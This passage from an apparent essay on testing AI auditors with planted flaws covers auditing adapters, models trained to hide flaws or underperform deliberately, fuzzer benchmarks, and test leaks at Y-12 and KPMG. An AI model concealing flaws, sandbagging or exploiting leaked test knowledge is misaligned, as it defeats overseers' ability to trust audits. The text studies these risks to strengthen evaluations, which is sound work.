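A validator's familiarity gap is its detection rate on flaws from familiar designers minus its rate on comparable flaws from new designers. The 54-point gap here is not a clean measure of this, because every *AuditBench* model had also learned to conceal its flaw, so the flaws were not fully comparable.

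The adapter also tended to report the flaws it had practised on when it was attached to a model that had none of them, especially the original, unmodified model. A client might then waste time looking for a problem that existed only in the auditor's training set.

More training could even reduce detection of serious flaws. When Shenoy and colleagues added a category of harmless roleplay to the training data, such as a medical expert who cares about safety, the average detection rate on the more harmful *AuditBench* behaviours fell from 40.5% to 25.6%. They suspect that training on so many harmless cases biased the adapter against predicting harm.

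Another experiment is more relevant to flaws that nobody planted. The adapter reported a flaw in 22% to 26% of answers if the model acquired it after the adapter's training, but in only 8% to 10% if the same flaw had been present in every practice model from the start. An auditor can therefore be less likely to report a flaw that all its practice models share. Real flaws in a developer's underlying model would be shared in this way, since every practice copy would inherit them.

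The adapters did generalise in some cases. On a larger language model, giving one to the *AuditBench* agent raised its success rate to 59%. Shenoy and colleagues put the next-best tool at 53%, but *AuditBench* gives 58.0% for text completion, so the adapter's lead may be much smaller. Shenoy and colleagues also tried an adapter on two deliberately underperforming models that human auditors had failed to identify in the UK AI Security Institute's auditing game. The adapter reported deliberate underperformance in 33.0% of answers, against 15.8% for similar models that were not underperforming deliberately. It did not identify the specific form of underperformance, and it had been trained on other models that underperform.

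Long practice on the same flaws can also make a flaw finder slightly worse on other models. In *WaXup*, Boëlle, Dixon and Ramé (2026) trained a similar adapter on 520 models. After 300 training steps, it had seen each model about 18 times and largely memorised them. Its detection rate on *AuditBench* peaked at about that point and then fell slightly, while its performance on the practice models kept improving. A commissioner who tested it only on the practice models would have missed the decline.

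Boëlle and colleagues tried to make memorising harder by blending pairs of practice models into new ones that combined both behaviours. This raised the adapter's best *AuditBench* result by 4.7 points, from roughly 15% to 20%, without planting more flaws. But blending can't supply kinds of flaw that the original collection lacks.

It helped most on models trained on demonstrations, which is how the practice models had acquired their flaws. On models trained on documents with the stronger concealment training, the rate stayed near 8%, and the original adapter did little better than no adapter. Text completion had found 82.6% of flaws in the larger models of this type. The two figures measure different things, since Boëlle and colleagues counted individual answers while the *AuditBench* agent had a whole audit and ten guesses. Even so, a flaw that is among the easiest for one method to find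 can be very hard for another to detect.

### Synthetic bugs in ordinary software

Software testers have used planted flaws for longer. A fuzzer is a program that looks for bugs by feeding another program huge numbers of altered inputs and recording which ones make it crash. Fuzzer developers need programs with known bugs to compare their tools. A system called LAVA creates such programs by inserting bugs automatically. Its best-known test set, LAVA-M, consists of four small programs, each with many inserted bugs.

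LAVA-M bugs all crash the program if a certain part of the input matches a fixed number. *Evaluating Fuzz Testing* (2018) reports that researchers had used the set to evaluate five fuzzers within two years. It also notes that relatively simple techniques can find all the bugs, and that the bugs may not resemble those in the wild closely enough.

*Evaluating Synthetic Bugs* (Bundt, Fasano and colleagues, 2022) measured how much a fuzzer can gain from knowing the pattern that planted bugs follow. The study ran eight fuzzers on LAVA-M and on 16 programs from a later bug-finding competition, using more than 80 years of processor time. In one comparison, the popular fuzzer AFL found 15 of 861 planted bugs. When given a list, which anyone can extract automatically, of the fixed numbers in the program under test, it found 655, because the list contained the numbers that trigger most of the planted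 bugs.

The same programs contained at least 50 real bugs that people had already reported, and the fuzzers found none of them. This was partly because of the set-up. Most of the real bugs are hard to notice without a special memory checker, which was switched off, and 17 of them can occur only with command-line options that the experiment did not use. The result is therefore weak evidence of how many real bugs the fuzzers could have found under better conditions.

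The bugs' locations are better evidence of a difference. In three programs with known real bugs, 172 of the 204 planted bugs were at most one step away from code that the fuzzers usually reached within an hour. Real bugs could be much further away. In the database program SQLite, the fuzzers never reached 34% of the blocks of code that run when known real bugs are triggered. Bundt and colleagues point out that years of testing have already removed the easy bugs from such programs. The remaining bugs are harder to find than a typical bug in new software.

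The fuzzer Finch shows a similar contrast. *Fuzzing with Quantitative and Adaptive Hot-Bytes Identification* (2023) reports that it found 2,229 bugs in one LAVA-M program within 24 hours. In a separate 24-hour test on ordinary programs, where the total number of bugs isn't known, Finch and another fuzzer, Angora, each found one previously unknown bug. The other fuzzers found none.

Fuzzer developers are the closest parallel to audit firms in this evidence, because they choose their techniques knowing that others will judge them on public test sets. *Systematic Assessment of Fuzzers using Mutation Analysis* (2022) cites later research which found that LAVA bugs encourage overfitting and that modern fuzzers have effectively solved them. That fits specialisation, but we can't tell from high scores why a developer chose a technique, because some methods that do well on planted bugs, such as calculating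 which input will reach a given line of code, are also useful on real ones.

Tests that use real bugs instead of planted ones are also biased. Known bugs are the ones that earlier tools and testers found, so a test that uses them favours tools that work in similar ways. *Systematic Assessment of Fuzzers using Mutation Analysis* gives the example of a program that accepts data in a strict format. If the known bugs came from a fuzzer that produces random input, most of them would be in the code that checks the format. A fuzzer that could get past this code and test the rest of the program would rank too low.

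There is also evidence that planted faults can be a good guide to real ones. In 2014, René Just and colleagues studied 357 real faults from five open-source programs. They planted faults by making small edits to the code, such as changing a plus sign to a minus, and checked which ones the programs' tests detected. Test sets that caught more planted faults also tended to catch more real ones, even after allowing for how much of the code they covered. For 73% of the real faults, a test that exposed the fault also caught additional planted ones.

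These small edits can go almost anywhere in a program and resemble ordinary slips by programmers, whereas LAVA-M bugs all depend on one kind of trigger. That may explain much of the difference between the two bodies of evidence. Just and colleagues did not study testers who compete for work by catching planted faults, so the relationship they found could weaken under that incentive.

The AI Cyber Challenge, a competition run by the US defence research agency DARPA, offered prizes for finding planted flaws. In its final in August 2025, seven teams entered automated systems that searched open-source software for security flaws and tried to repair them. The systems found 54 planted flaws and 18 real ones. Competing for prizes on planted flaws didn't stop them from finding real ones, but it may have reduced the number they found. Nobody knows what the same systems would have found without the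 competition.

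## When one organisation both designs the test and takes it

An audit firm that specialises still has to guess what the next test will contain. If the firm also helps design the test, its auditors may be able to find out. American nuclear sites have had this problem for decades. They test their guards with mock attacks, and the companies that employ the guards have often helped plan or carry out the attacks.

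A mock attack works much like a planted-flaw test, with the guards in the validator's place. Real attacks are too rare to give guards a track record, so designers choose a target and a way in, and the commissioner, who knows the details in advance, learns whether the guards can stop the attack. If the guards also know the details, their score is weak evidence that they could stop a real one.

### Oak Ridge, 2003

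The Y-12 complex in Oak Ridge, Tennessee, makes parts for nuclear weapons and stores enriched uranium for the US Department of Energy (DOE). A live exercise there cost between $50,000 and $85,000, so planners simulated attacks on a computer and staged only some of them. On 26 June 2003 the guards faced four staged attacks. The simulations had predicted that the guards would decisively lose two, but they won all four.

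The site manager suspected a leak and called in DOE's inspector general. The inspector general's report, *Protective Force Performance Test Improprieties* (2004), found that two members of the guard force who were due to take part in the exercise had watched simulations of all four attacks the day before. The order of the attacks was secret, but the investigators watched the simulations and concluded that anyone who had seen them could tell from certain events which attack was under way and work out the rest of the plan. Guards also told the investigators that after the first attack, word of the order of the other three spread through the lower ranks.

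The two men denied that the simulations had affected what they did or what they told others to do. The investigators did not disprove this, but they concluded that the preview had tainted the results and made them unreliable, whether or not the men had acted on it. The simulations might have underestimated the guards, which is the kind of error a live exercise is supposed to reveal. After the leak, nobody could tell whether the guards had beaten the predictions through skill or because they had advance information.

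The guards worked for a contractor, Wackenhut Services, whose fee depended partly on DOE's rating of its performance. Wackenhut's staff also helped plan the exercises in detail. The published findings don't establish that this dual role caused the leak, because witnesses disagreed about who had authorised the viewing and privacy law kept the details out of the public version. The investigators still urged DOE to reconsider whether one contractor should both plan the exercises and defend against them, and called for more "firewalls", or controls that stop information from passing between planners and defenders.

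### Allegations going back to the 1980s

The investigators interviewed more than 30 current and former guards and supervisors. Several described similar leaks since the mid-1980s, a period when several contractors had guarded the site. They said managers had told guards which building and wall the attackers would choose, what they were after, and whether they would create a diversion. Before one exercise in late 2000 or early 2001, guards reportedly learned the target, the exact number of attackers and where the diversion would be about three weeks ahead, which gave them time to prepare a special plan.

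Some of the alleged tricks would have worked even if the planners had kept the plan secret. A guard would follow the attackers while they toured the site before an exercise. Managers replaced poorly prepared guards with their best ones, or kept six or seven extra guards armed and waiting. Some guards were said to have removed the batteries from the laser-tag equipment that registered simulated gunshots, or smeared its sensors with mud or Vaseline, so that nobody could "kill" them. Newer equipment could record each participant's movements and expose some of this tampering, but nobody had used the recordings to check either of the two exercises that the investigators reviewed.

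The evidence for all this is testimony. The DOE Office of Inspector General called the accounts credible and compelling, but it found no documents to support or refute them, and the witnesses knew of none. Two Wackenhut employees whom witnesses had named said they had never given guards secret information about a test. They said Wackenhut trained its guards to defend the most vulnerable parts of the site, and the exercises concentrated on the same places. A guard who didn't know why the training had focused on a certain building might therefore, they said, assume that somebody had leaked the plan.

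That could explain why guards had trained at the right building, but it less easily explains advance knowledge of the number of attackers or the place of a diversion. Another allegation, that extra guards had taken part in past exercises, has firmer support because a Wackenhut official had acknowledged it to a senior DOE official. The investigators heard that the company had changed its procedures after its managers learned of the practice in late 2000 or 2001.

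Even if the innocent explanation is true, the scores may have been too high. Wackenhut decided where its guards should train and helped to plan the attacks, so its view of the site's weak points could influence both. The guards were training for the attacks that mattered most if that view was right, but if the company had overlooked a weak point, they wouldn't have trained there and the exercise might not have tested it.

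### The written test of 2012

In July 2012 Y-12 suffered a real security breach, and DOE sent a team to inspect its guard force. The inspection included a written test of the guards' knowledge. At about 11pm the night before the test, an inspector found a copy in the patrol car of the guard official who was escorting him. Many guards and their supervisors had already received the questions and answers. DOE suspended testing while the inspectors wrote new questions.

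The DOE Office of Inspector General's *Review of the Compromise of Security Test Materials* (2012) traces how the test reached the guards. The inspectors had emailed it to B&W, the company that ran Y-12, and to the local federal office for an accuracy check. The email was encrypted and went only to "trusted agents", people allowed to see test material in advance. B&W forwarded it to a manager at the guard company, WSI-Oak Ridge, who was not a trusted agent. The manager passed it to two officers. One of them sent back comments, then mentioned the "job knowledge questions" at a supervisors' meeting and emailed them to the shift captains as a study aid. The captains forwarded them to lieutenants, and one lieutenant made copies for the guards.

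Everyone at the guard company who testified denied any intent to cheat. The supervisors said they had overlooked the heading that identified the document as a test. The investigators had no direct evidence against them, but found their account hard to believe. The officer who emailed the questions to the captains had warned them that it "would not be a good idea" for guards to have the questions in hand during an audit. The guard company later gave B&W two copies of this email, one without the warning. The officer said he had only meant that the material was sensitive, and that he had considered altering the email, decided against it, and then printed the altered version by mistake. The investigators couldn't determine whether this was true, and the company fired him.

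The guards' side saw the test in advance because the government needed its expertise. DOE officials explained that federal staff at such sites often didn't know enough about guard operations to check the questions. The federal official at Y-12 who received the test said that commenting on it wasn't his job. The DOE Office of Inspector General regarded this lack of knowledge and involvement as an underlying cause of the leak. The National Nuclear Security Administration, the part of DOE responsible for Y-12, disagreed and blamed a contractor official for abusing the role of trusted agent. The two explanations are compatible. The contractor official leaked the test, but he could do so only because DOE relied on contractors to check it.

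DOE then began using emails that recipients couldn't forward, and at least once its staff went through the test material with reviewers in person. But earlier leaks may have gone unnoticed. A senior B&W official told the investigators that he had handled test questions the same way at another nuclear site. B&W later asked the DOE Office of Inspector General to make clear that he had shared those questions with guard managers for checking, and had not routinely given them to guards. But the leak at Y-12 also began with a request for guard managers to check the questions.

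### Wackenhut on both sides

A different agency, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), regulates commercial nuclear power plants. In its "force-on-force" exercises, mock attackers try to reach the equipment that keeps a reactor safe and simulate destroying it. Before September 2001, the attackers were police officers or guards, sometimes from the plant being tested. Trials after that month's terrorist attacks showed that mock attackers were not always good enough to be credible. The NRC decided the industry should create a trained, permanent team.

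In June 2004 the industry's trade association, the Nuclear Energy Institute (NEI), gave the contract to the Wackenhut Corporation, the parent company of the Oak Ridge contractor. Wackenhut already guarded about half the country's nuclear power plants. The NRC Office of the Inspector General's *NRC's Oversight of the Force-on-Force Program* (2006) says the choice surprised people inside the agency. The official who had drawn up the options had imagined NEI borrowing guards from across the industry for two or three years at a time, and had never considered that it might hire a security company. Critics in Congress and elsewhere saw a conflict of interest, and one public interest group said Wackenhut's attackers could easily "throw" an exercise at a plant that Wackenhut guarded. An NRC division director also worried that the attackers might be more aggressive at plants guarded by Wackenhut's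 competitors than at those guarded by Wackenhut.

There were good reasons to recruit attackers from the industry. NRC staff expected a permanent team to be more consistent, and NEI said it chose Wackenhut partly for its experience of plant security and of such exercises. The staff thought the most important benefit was that the attackers would go home and teach their colleagues how to resist an attack. Unlike the critics, industry representatives feared that a permanent team would become so skilled that it exceeded the threat plants must be able to defeat.

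Wackenhut's officials argued that any company would have faced the same suspicion, since every security firm with the right experience guards a plant. But DOE had offered the NRC an alternative in June 2003, the month of the tainted exercise at Y-12. DOE would supply a team of attackers, probably hired from Wackenhut Services, the Oak Ridge contractor, which guarded no commercial nuclear plants. The NRC's staff left this offer out of the written options they gave the commissioners. The inspector general considered it viable and thought they should have included it. Using this team would have reduced the conflict without removing it, because the attackers' employer still belonged to the Wackenhut Corporation.

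The NRC asked NEI how it would prevent favouritism. NEI and Wackenhut made three commitments, and people who handled sensitive plans also signed secrecy agreements. Some of these safeguards were easier to check than others:

| Safeguard | How anyone could check it |
|---|---|
| The manager of the attackers reports to Wackenhut's chief executive instead of the head of its guards | An NRC official reviewed the organisation chart and met the chief executive, but NEI said it had to take his word |
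| No attacker takes part at his or her home plant | Compare the team list with the plant |
| The team includes people from plants that other firms guard (about a third of the attackers came from other firms) | Read the team list |
| People who receive exercise plans sign trusted-agent agreements | The signatures are easy to check, but not whether people keep their promise |

These rules left obvious gaps. A Wackenhut employee who couldn't attack his own plant could still attack another plant where Wackenhut supplied the guards. Under the new reporting line, the head of the guards no longer supervised the attackers, but the managers of both groups still answered to a chief executive whose company earned money from both contracts. Having outsiders on the team probably did more to prevent cheating, because anyone who wanted to lose an exercise on purpose would have had to persuade people from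 rival firms or keep it secret from them.

The NRC also had its own controls. It chose the targets and approved the attack plans, and its contractors followed the attackers during each exercise. Its inspectors knew how long a guard should take to move between posts after an alarm, so a guard who arrived suspiciously early might alert them that the plans had leaked. The inspector general's staff observed exercises at three plants and saw no sign of a leak.

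The NRC Office of the Inspector General concluded that NEI and Wackenhut had taken reasonable steps, and that the NRC's inspectors appeared able to detect irregularities. It also concluded that nobody could guarantee complete separation between Wackenhut's guards and attackers, or be certain that they didn't exchange plans. The commitments were voluntary, and the NRC had no authority to enforce them.

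The clearest weakness was the NRC's handling of its schedule. Plants received ten weeks' notice of an exercise, which they needed for safety and logistics. But the NRC sent the dates up to six months ahead to NEI, which needed them only to pass on to Wackenhut, and gave two of its own contractors a three-year schedule. An official at one plant operator tried to find out a date early, and one of the operator's employees, on loan to NEI, may have supplied it. The Wackenhut vice president in charge of the attackers received the schedule without first signing the special secrecy agreement that covered it. When he moved to another job within Wackenhut in March 2006, he may still have remembered some of the dates.

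An NRC commissioner pointed out that the earlier system had a more obvious conflict of interest, because plants could use their own guards as attackers. The new arrangement improved on that, but it also concentrated the risk in one company, so a single leak or decision to go easy could have affected half the country's plants.

### Letting plants write their own exercises

In 2005 Congress required the exercises at least once every three years and directed the NRC to mitigate conflicts of interest that could influence the results. By early 2026 the NRC listed three main protections: the attackers were independent of the plant, the government supplied standard laser equipment, and NRC staff wrote the attack scenarios with little involvement from the plant. Plants also run their own exercises, which have none of these protections, though NRC inspectors sometimes observe them.

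The NRC's *Recommendations for Revising the Security Baseline Inspection Program* (2026) contains a staff proposal to relax the third protection. The NRC would still choose the targets, the lines of attack and the attackers' capabilities, but the plant could write the detailed scenario itself, subject to the NRC's approval. The staff estimated that approving a plant's scenarios would take 32 hours of inspectors' time, while writing them would take 96. The staff still wanted the NRC to run the exercises, and to hold two per visit because a single one might end quickly or test only a narrow line of attack.

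The commissioners went further in April 2026. In the NRC's *Staff Requirements* (2026), they approved the larger role for plants but allowed only one NRC-run exercise per inspection. After the current three-year cycle ends in 2028, the NRC is to stop running exercises and observe one that the plant runs. The NRC would also stop providing the laser equipment and the mock attackers, so all three protections could disappear unless the agency finds replacements. The staff must give the commissioners a transition plan by June 2028.

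Supporters of the change expect more realistic exercises. "They know their facilities better than we do," NRC official Jeremy Groom said in Nuclear News' *NRC approves overhaul of FOF inspections, baseline security programs* (2026), adding that the NRC would still pick the target. The change also has a precedent in emergency drills, for which plants already write the scenarios. The NRC expects its revised security inspections as a whole to need about half the previous resources, according to its *Backgrounder on Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Security Inspection Program* (2026).

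The NRC is also dropping the labels "effective" and "ineffective". Its staff believed these had created a win-or-lose mindset and led to arguments over scenarios. Under their proposal, a plant that fails to stop the attackers no longer receives a formal finding for the failure, though it still has to correct any weaknesses. This could discourage plants from rigging exercises, since they have less to gain when nobody scores the result. It also makes a decline in performance harder to notice. The NRC has reported the number of failures to Congress every year, and the staff acknowledged that the report's format would have to change because there would be no formal outcomes to count.

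The physicist Edwin Lyman, who directs nuclear power safety at the Union of Concerned Scientists, is among the strongest critics. In the group's statement *US Nuclear Counter-Terrorism Inspections Weakened as NRC Loses Independence* (2026), he compared the future exercises to professional wrestling and said that the conflicts of interest would violate the NRC's mandate from Congress. He adds in *The NRC is Regulating Nuclear Security like it's September 10, 2001* (2026) that the NRC's staff had not offered the commissioners this option. The industry had proposed much the same thing before September 2001. David Orrik, who led the NRC's exercises at the time, called it "meaningless NRC rubber-stamping" of whatever the industry decided it could afford.

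Lyman's history offers some support for independent testing. By 1998 the NRC had tested 57 plants, and 27 of them had failed to stop the attackers despite strengthening their defences for the tests. Lyman writes that the NRC supplied the attackers then, but according to the 2006 inquiry by the NRC's inspector general, the industry supplied them and the NRC chose the targets. If the inquiry is right, exercises could expose serious weaknesses even with attackers from the industry, as long as the regulator controlled what they attacked.

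Plants now fail far less often. The NRC's *Report to Congress on the Security Inspection Program for Commercial Power Reactors* lists 33 exercises in 2025, of which two were ineffective and one was marginal. No year since 2018 has had more than two ineffective exercises. Supporters can cite this as evidence that plants have earned more trust, and critics can reply that independent exercises helped reduce failures and still catch a few each year. A low failure rate could also mean that the exercises have become easier. Outsiders can judge between these explanations only if someone other than the plant controls how hard the exercises are, and the NRC is giving up that control.

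The staff acknowledged some of these problems, listing uneven scenarios from plant to plant and doubts about independence among the drawbacks of their own proposal. They also plan to adopt a scoring method, similar to one DOE already uses, that limits how many of the attackers' possible capabilities a scenario can combine. This is meant to keep scenarios within what a private guard force could reasonably defeat. But the industry is drafting the NRC's version, so the companies being tested will propose the maximum difficulty as well as write the scenarios. The NRC will evaluate the method before adopting it.

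### The same channels in an AI audit firm

Suppose an evaluation firm sells audits and also has a team that designs the planted flaws for a regulator's test of AI auditors. The firm's auditing team, which is separate, takes that test. The nuclear cases suggest several ways the firm's score could end up too high, but they are analogies and don't show how often any of this happens in AI.

The auditors could get a preview, as the guards did in 2003. Designers have to confirm that a flaw is present and that someone could find it, and the easiest way is to run the firm's own auditing agent on the model. The people who maintain the agent would then see which flaws it had missed and could improve it before the test. They wouldn't have to know which flaw the regulator would use. If they had seen four candidates, they might be able to identify the one in the test from a single odd answer by the model.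 Even a rough idea of the possible flaws can be valuable, as Liu and Yang's audit script showed.

A leak like the one at Y-12 in 2012 could start with a regulator that lacks technical staff. The regulator might ask outside experts whether the planted flaws were realistic, and many of those experts might work for firms that take the test. One of them could forward the file to a colleague, who adds it to a folder of practice examples that the firm's auditing agent later trains on. This could happen without anyone intending to cheat. Such a leak would be harder to repair than the one at Y-12, where the inspectors only had to write new questions. The regulator would need newly trained models, and the firm might have to retrain its agent without the leaked examples.

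Wackenhut's innocent explanation may describe the hardest problem to solve, because it doesn't involve a leak. Two teams in one firm are likely to share training code and opinions about which flaws matter. The auditors would therefore be good at finding the flaws their colleagues think of planting, even if a firewall kept the designers' files from them. The adapters that Shenoy and colleagues trained also did far better on flaws planted by their own designers than on flaws planted by another group, although the other group's models had learned to hide their flaws.

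If every auditor takes the same test, the firm could also disadvantage competitors by choosing flaws that its own tools find more easily than theirs do. This is the AI equivalent of attacking a rival's plant more aggressively. If buyers choose the auditor with the highest score, a small advantage might be enough to win their business.

A regulator might try to keep control by choosing the flaw and leaving the details to the firm, as the NRC now does with targets and scenarios. In AI, the details can matter more than the choice of flaw. In *AuditBench*, the best tool found most flaws that designers had planted by training on documents, but missed most of the same flaws when designers had trained on demonstrations instead. If a regulator specified only that the model should flatter users, the firm could still largely control how hard the flaw was to find through its choice of training method.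 Approving the finished model would help only if the regulator's staff could judge that difficulty. DOE's staff lacked that kind of knowledge in 2012, so the department relied on contractors.

Some of the cruder tricks at Oak Ridge have equivalents too. A firm could assign its best auditors to the test, or give them far more time and computing power than a paying client would get. A firm that keeps its own record of hours and computing could understate them. The regulator could prevent some of this by running the test on its own computers, where it can count every query.

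AI firms could build a firewall that is stronger than Wackenhut's in some ways. Computers can record who opens a file, and a regulator can compare those records with the lists of designers and auditors. The regulator still couldn't check what colleagues say in private, and a chief executive in charge of both teams would still benefit from a high score. But the regulator's contract with the firm could require the separation and let the regulator inspect the records and cancel the firm's score after a breach, powers the NRC did not have over Wackenhut.

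## When staff move between tester and tested

A firewall inside a firm doesn't stop someone who designs tests from leaving to work for a company being tested. The best-documented case is from financial auditing, where the accounting firm KPMG hired staff from the regulator that inspected its work and used them to learn what the regulator would look at next.

The regulator, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), checks a sample of each firm's audits for real mistakes, not planted ones. The secret was which audits it would choose. For an AI validator, the equivalent would be finding out which of its jobs are tests.

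### How KPMG got the inspection lists

The PCAOB inspected 50 of KPMG's audits in 2013 and found deficiencies in 23 (46%), up from 34% a year earlier, according to the US Securities and Exchange Commission's order *In the Matter of KPMG LLP* (2019). KPMG admitted the facts in the order.

To improve its inspection results, KPMG hired Brian Sweet, who had worked on the PCAOB team that inspected the firm. His pay rose from about $240,000 to $525,000, according to *How Accountants Took Washington’s Revolving Door to a Criminal Extreme*, an investigation by the watchdog group POGO. Before he left the PCAOB in April 2015, Sweet copied confidential files to a personal hard drive. The files included the list of KPMG audits that the PCAOB planned to inspect that year, the topics its inspectors would focus on, and its criteria for choosing audits.

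Within days of Sweet's arrival, his new manager, Thomas Whittle, asked for the list and passed it to his own boss, David Middendorf. By then KPMG had locked the files of all but two of the audits, and the SEC found no sign that anyone changed them. The list was still useful. Sweet told some of the partners in charge why the PCAOB had picked their audits, so they could prepare their answers. KPMG's managers believed good answers made inspectors less likely to record a deficiency.

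Sweet also pushed KPMG to hire a friend, Cynthia Holder, who was still a PCAOB inspector. She sent him a confidential document eight days after he started, and joined the firm that August. Sweet later testified that while she was still inspecting a KPMG audit, she asked him whether to report a possible problem and agreed when he advised against it. POGO reports that he also said another PCAOB employee had sent him a résumé and then was lenient with KPMG in an inspection. If so, the prospect of a job was weakening inspections before these people moved.

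The next two lists came from Jeffrey Wada, a friend of Holder's who had stayed at the PCAOB. In March 2016, soon after he missed a promotion, he read her the names of 13 KPMG clients whose audits the PCAOB planned to inspect. KPMG had already issued its opinions on the clients' accounts, but this time it could still edit the files, because professional standards gave it 45 days to assemble the final paperwork. Sweet, Holder and others reviewed the files of seven banks on the list and suggested changes to the audit teams. A partner hid the reason for the reviews by presenting them as a routine part of a programme that covered 35 banks.

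In February 2017 Wada supplied a list of 47 audits, which was valuable mostly because KPMG hadn't finished them. When Sweet asked what to do with the list, Middendorf replied that the information was "too good not to use". But one of the partners Sweet warned became suspicious. Her concerns reached the firm's management, which told the PCAOB and began an investigation.

### What inspectors found at other banks

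The clearest effect of the 2016 leak was on audits of banks' loan-loss allowances, the money banks set aside for loans that borrowers may not repay. Inspectors had often criticised KPMG's work on the general part of this allowance, but in 2016 they made no comments on it. The PCAOB classed two of the audits Sweet had reviewed as "positive quality events", meaning they were good enough that it wanted to know why. Whittle worried that the deficiencies would return if KPMG couldn't get the next list, and that the firm would struggle to explain them.

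After KPMG confessed, the PCAOB inspected audits of ten other banks to replace the ones KPMG had known about. The SEC reports that six of the ten audits had deficiencies in the work on the loan-loss allowance.

This is close to a natural experiment, because the firm, the regulator and the inspection year were the same and only the advance notice differed. Luck is an unlikely explanation. If inspectors had examined only six of the banks on the leaked list, and all 16 audits had been equally likely to fail, the chance that all six failures would fall among the ten replacements is about 2.6%.

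The comparison still has weaknesses. Nobody assigned banks to the two groups at random, and the replacements may have been harder to audit. The inspectors knew by then that KPMG had cheated, so they may have inspected more closely. The two results also aren't exactly comparable, since the clean result covered only the general part of the allowance, while the six deficiencies could involve any part of it.

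Some of the improvement was real. Sweet testified that the secret review of one audit found such serious problems that KPMG changed its conclusion, so the leak made that audit more accurate. The harm was that KPMG gave this extra attention to the audits it expected inspectors to see, while the PCAOB treated them as a sample of KPMG's ordinary work.

### Documents, contacts and a sense of how testers think

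Documents are the easiest thing to catch someone taking, and many go out of date. Sweet's list of targets was useless once the 2015 inspections were over, although the selection criteria would have stayed useful for longer. A designer of planted flaws might take a description of the flaws, the data used to train them into the model, or a copy of the finished model.

When documents go out of date, contacts can supply new ones. Holder's friendship with Wada gave KPMG the 2016 and 2017 lists, long after she and Sweet had left the PCAOB. Contacts can also matter when nobody has changed jobs. At Middendorf's trial, witnesses described meetings at which a PCAOB board member, Jay Hanson, discussed the agendas of upcoming board meetings with KPMG's leaders, once at an airport wine bar. POGO notes that nobody suggested this was a crime. Hanson said he had offered such meetings to every firm, which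 would at least have kept one firm from gaining an advantage over the others.

A former tester also knows what worries testers, what they consider too obvious to check, and which kinds of evidence persuade them. Using this knowledge is generally lawful, and nobody can make a person give it back, but it becomes less useful over time. Whittle told Sweet that he was most valuable on his first day and would become less so as the PCAOB changed its staff and found new concerns.

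Some of this knowledge improves audits. The accounting firm EY told POGO that people with government experience improve its service to clients, and someone who has spent a year hiding flaws in AI models would probably be good at finding real ones. But a former designer also knows things that are useful only in the test, such as a team's habit of planting one flaw per model or its preference for a quick training method. As in the two-family example, a validator with a rough idea of the mix of planted flaws can raise its score while finding fewer real flaws.

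In financial auditing, staff commonly move in both directions between the accounting firms and their US regulator, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB). The Project On Government Oversight searched LinkedIn profiles in 2019 and estimated that more than 40% of PCAOB staff had worked for one of the four largest accounting firms. It also found more than 160 people at those firms who had worked for the PCAOB. Half of the profiles of current employees who had moved directly between the two showed a gap of two months or less. These counts leave out anyone without a profile. There is no reason to think most of the people who moved took documents with them.

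The PCAOB's ethics code permanently bars former staff from practising before the board on matters they worked on, and bars them for a year on anything else. This limits who can represent a firm before the regulator, but a former inspector could still do a lot of damage by talking to colleagues. KPMG has since adopted a stricter rule. A spokesperson told POGO that the firm doesn't recruit directly from its regulators or directly hire anyone who handled KPMG matters for one. A delay before hiring makes a recruit's documents more dated and contacts weaker, but does less to reduce their general sense of how testers think.

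### When prediction becomes leakage

In April 2015, the month before Sweet arrived, KPMG hired an outside consultant to predict which audits the PCAOB would inspect in 2016. A firm can do this honestly by looking for patterns in which of its audits the regulator has picked before.

Sweet said that Middendorf and Whittle then told him to share everything he knew about how the PCAOB made its choices. A KPMG director passed the confidential criteria to the consultant. In September Sweet spoke to the consultant directly and explained how inspectors used confidential information from the SEC and other parts of the PCAOB. According to the SEC, he told his managers that he had spent "quite a bit of time" trying to guide the modelling.

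Anyone who saw only the forecast would have had trouble telling that it now relied on leaked criteria instead of guesswork, because either way it would be a list of audits with a probability beside each. Deleting Sweet's files afterwards wouldn't have removed the criteria's influence on the forecast.

An AI audit firm could do the same thing more gradually. It might start by collecting every published planted-flaw test and estimating which flaw families are likely to come up, which is ordinary preparation. It might then hire a former test designer, who looks at the estimates and says that one seems too high. The designer hasn't shared any documents and may not have broken any promises. But after a dozen such remarks, the estimates would reflect the design team's plans as well as its published tests.

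Accuracy is a poor way to tell whether a forecast of the planted flaws relied on inside knowledge, because a designer with fixed habits is easy to predict without it. Controlling what goes into the forecast would be more useful. The firm could record its sources and keep people who recently designed tests out of the forecasting, and the commissioner could ask someone else to reproduce the forecast from public material. Rotating designers or assigning them at random would also make both honest and dishonest forecasts less useful.

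### Why the fraud convictions did not last

KPMG paid a $50 million penalty and had to hire an independent consultant to review its ethics controls (SEC, *KPMG Paying $50 Million Penalty for Illicit Use of PCAOB Data*, 2019). The penalty also covered cheating on internal training exams. Auditors who had passed sent their answers to colleagues, and some lowered an exam's pass mark by altering its web link, at times passing with less than a quarter of the answers right.

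The criminal cases failed. Sweet, Whittle, Holder and another partner, David Britt, had pleaded guilty, and in 2019 a jury had convicted Middendorf and Wada of wire fraud, which involves taking property. In 2022 a federal appeals court ruled in a different case, *United States v. Blaszczak*, that advance knowledge of an agency's planned regulation was not government property. Prosecutors then conceded that they hadn't proved the PCAOB's information was property, according to King & Spalding's *Second Circuit Remands Appeals of Former PCAOB Inspection Leader* (2023), and the court sent the case against Middendorf and Wada back for dismissal.

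In March 2024, after Holder had served her eight-month sentence, a judge threw out her convictions too, on similar grounds for the fraud counts. The convictions of the other three who had pleaded guilty were also vacated, according to Bloomberg Government's *One-time PCAOB, KPMG Exec Gets Her Fraud Convictions Thrown Out* (2024).

The courts were deciding what counts as property, so their rulings don't mean that the leaks didn't happen or that the PCAOB allowed them. KPMG's own penalty was based instead on a professional rule that requires accounting firms to act with integrity.

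A regulator that tests AI validators would therefore be unwise to leave deterrence to prosecutors. A court might protect a private company's flaw designs more than a regulator's plans, but nobody should depend on that. Besides cancelling a score, the commissioner could reserve the right in its contract to recover the fee and bar the firm from later tests. *Frontier AI Auditing*, a 2026 report from the institute AVERI, also points to the value of an oversight board, modelled on the PCAOB, that could inspect AI auditors' work and revoke their credentials.

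### A small field in which everyone has worked together

AI evaluation has far fewer specialists than accounting. METR, a nonprofit that tests the most advanced AI agents, has to compete with the leading AI companies for staff, according to its founder (Barnes, *ElizabethBarnes's quick takes*). Many experts also own shares in these companies, and *Frontier AI Auditing* warns that excluding all of them could leave too few qualified auditors. AVERI's founder, Miles Brundage, used to work on policy at OpenAI (Kahn, 2026, *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute*). Such moves are hard to discourage, partly because former employees know how the companies work.

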